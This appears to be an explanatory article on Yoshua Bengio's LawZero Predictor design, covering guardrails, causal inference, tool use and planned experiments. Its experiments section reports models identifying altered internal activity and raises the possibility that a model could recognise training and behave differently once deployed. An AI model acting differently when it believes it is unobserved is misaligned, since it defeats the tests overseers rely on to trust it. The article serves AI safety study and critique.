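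In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio proposed training the agent and the guardrail together, and keeping the agent away from actions whose risk the guardrail cannot estimate reliably. He said the same mathematics could provide guarantees for such an agent. The 2026 safety argument covers only the Predictor and leaves agents and groups of interacting Predictors to future work.

Another objection in the same critique is that a system cannot learn what causes what by observation alone. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together, but banning ice cream would not prevent drownings. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes usually come before effects, and that people often describe causes correctly. Bengio's design could also learn from records of others' experiments and actions. Where the evidence fits several causal theories, the Predictor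 should spread its probability across them. This is honest, but it may leave the system less useful than one that can run an experiment to distinguish between them.

Bengio and colleagues would let the outer program search databases, run code or gather other information under audited rules. Tool use must reduce uncertainty about the current question, and training must not reward the Predictor for using tools to steer the world. Allowing tools partly answers the objection that a passive system will fall behind, but it makes safety depend more on the outer program.

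Another worry in the critique is that training on human text produces a model that can play a malicious character. Recording text as claims should stop the Predictor from taking on a character's aims when it answers factual questions. But "What would a skilled fraudster write next?" is also a factual question, and an accurate answer could be a convincing fraud. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave. This would block many dangerous requests, but also many useful forecasts about people.

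### Experiments still to come

No published experiment appears to have tested the full design. In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed one experimental paper, which studied existing language models, not a trained Predictor. The list was incomplete, since it left out the 2026 safety argument.

In that experiment, researchers altered a model's internal activity while it read one sentence in a passage, either by blanking out some of it or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell the two kinds of alteration apart. Developers have used blanking out during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use such signals to recognise that it is being trained. A system that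 could do this might behave differently once people used it, which is one reason to want a safety argument that doesn't rely only on tests.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch, and to retrain existing models using the new kind of data and training objective. These experiments would measure whether models became more honest without losing ability. They could also test whether a Predictor distinguishes claims from facts on subjects where it has seen few measurements.

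Retraining an existing language model is cheaper than training a Predictor from scratch, but the mathematical guarantees apply only to a Predictor trained from scratch, because an existing model may already have acquired goals from human text or reinforcement learning. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April 2026, and Bengio said training a full-sized version would need support from companies, governments or much larger donors.
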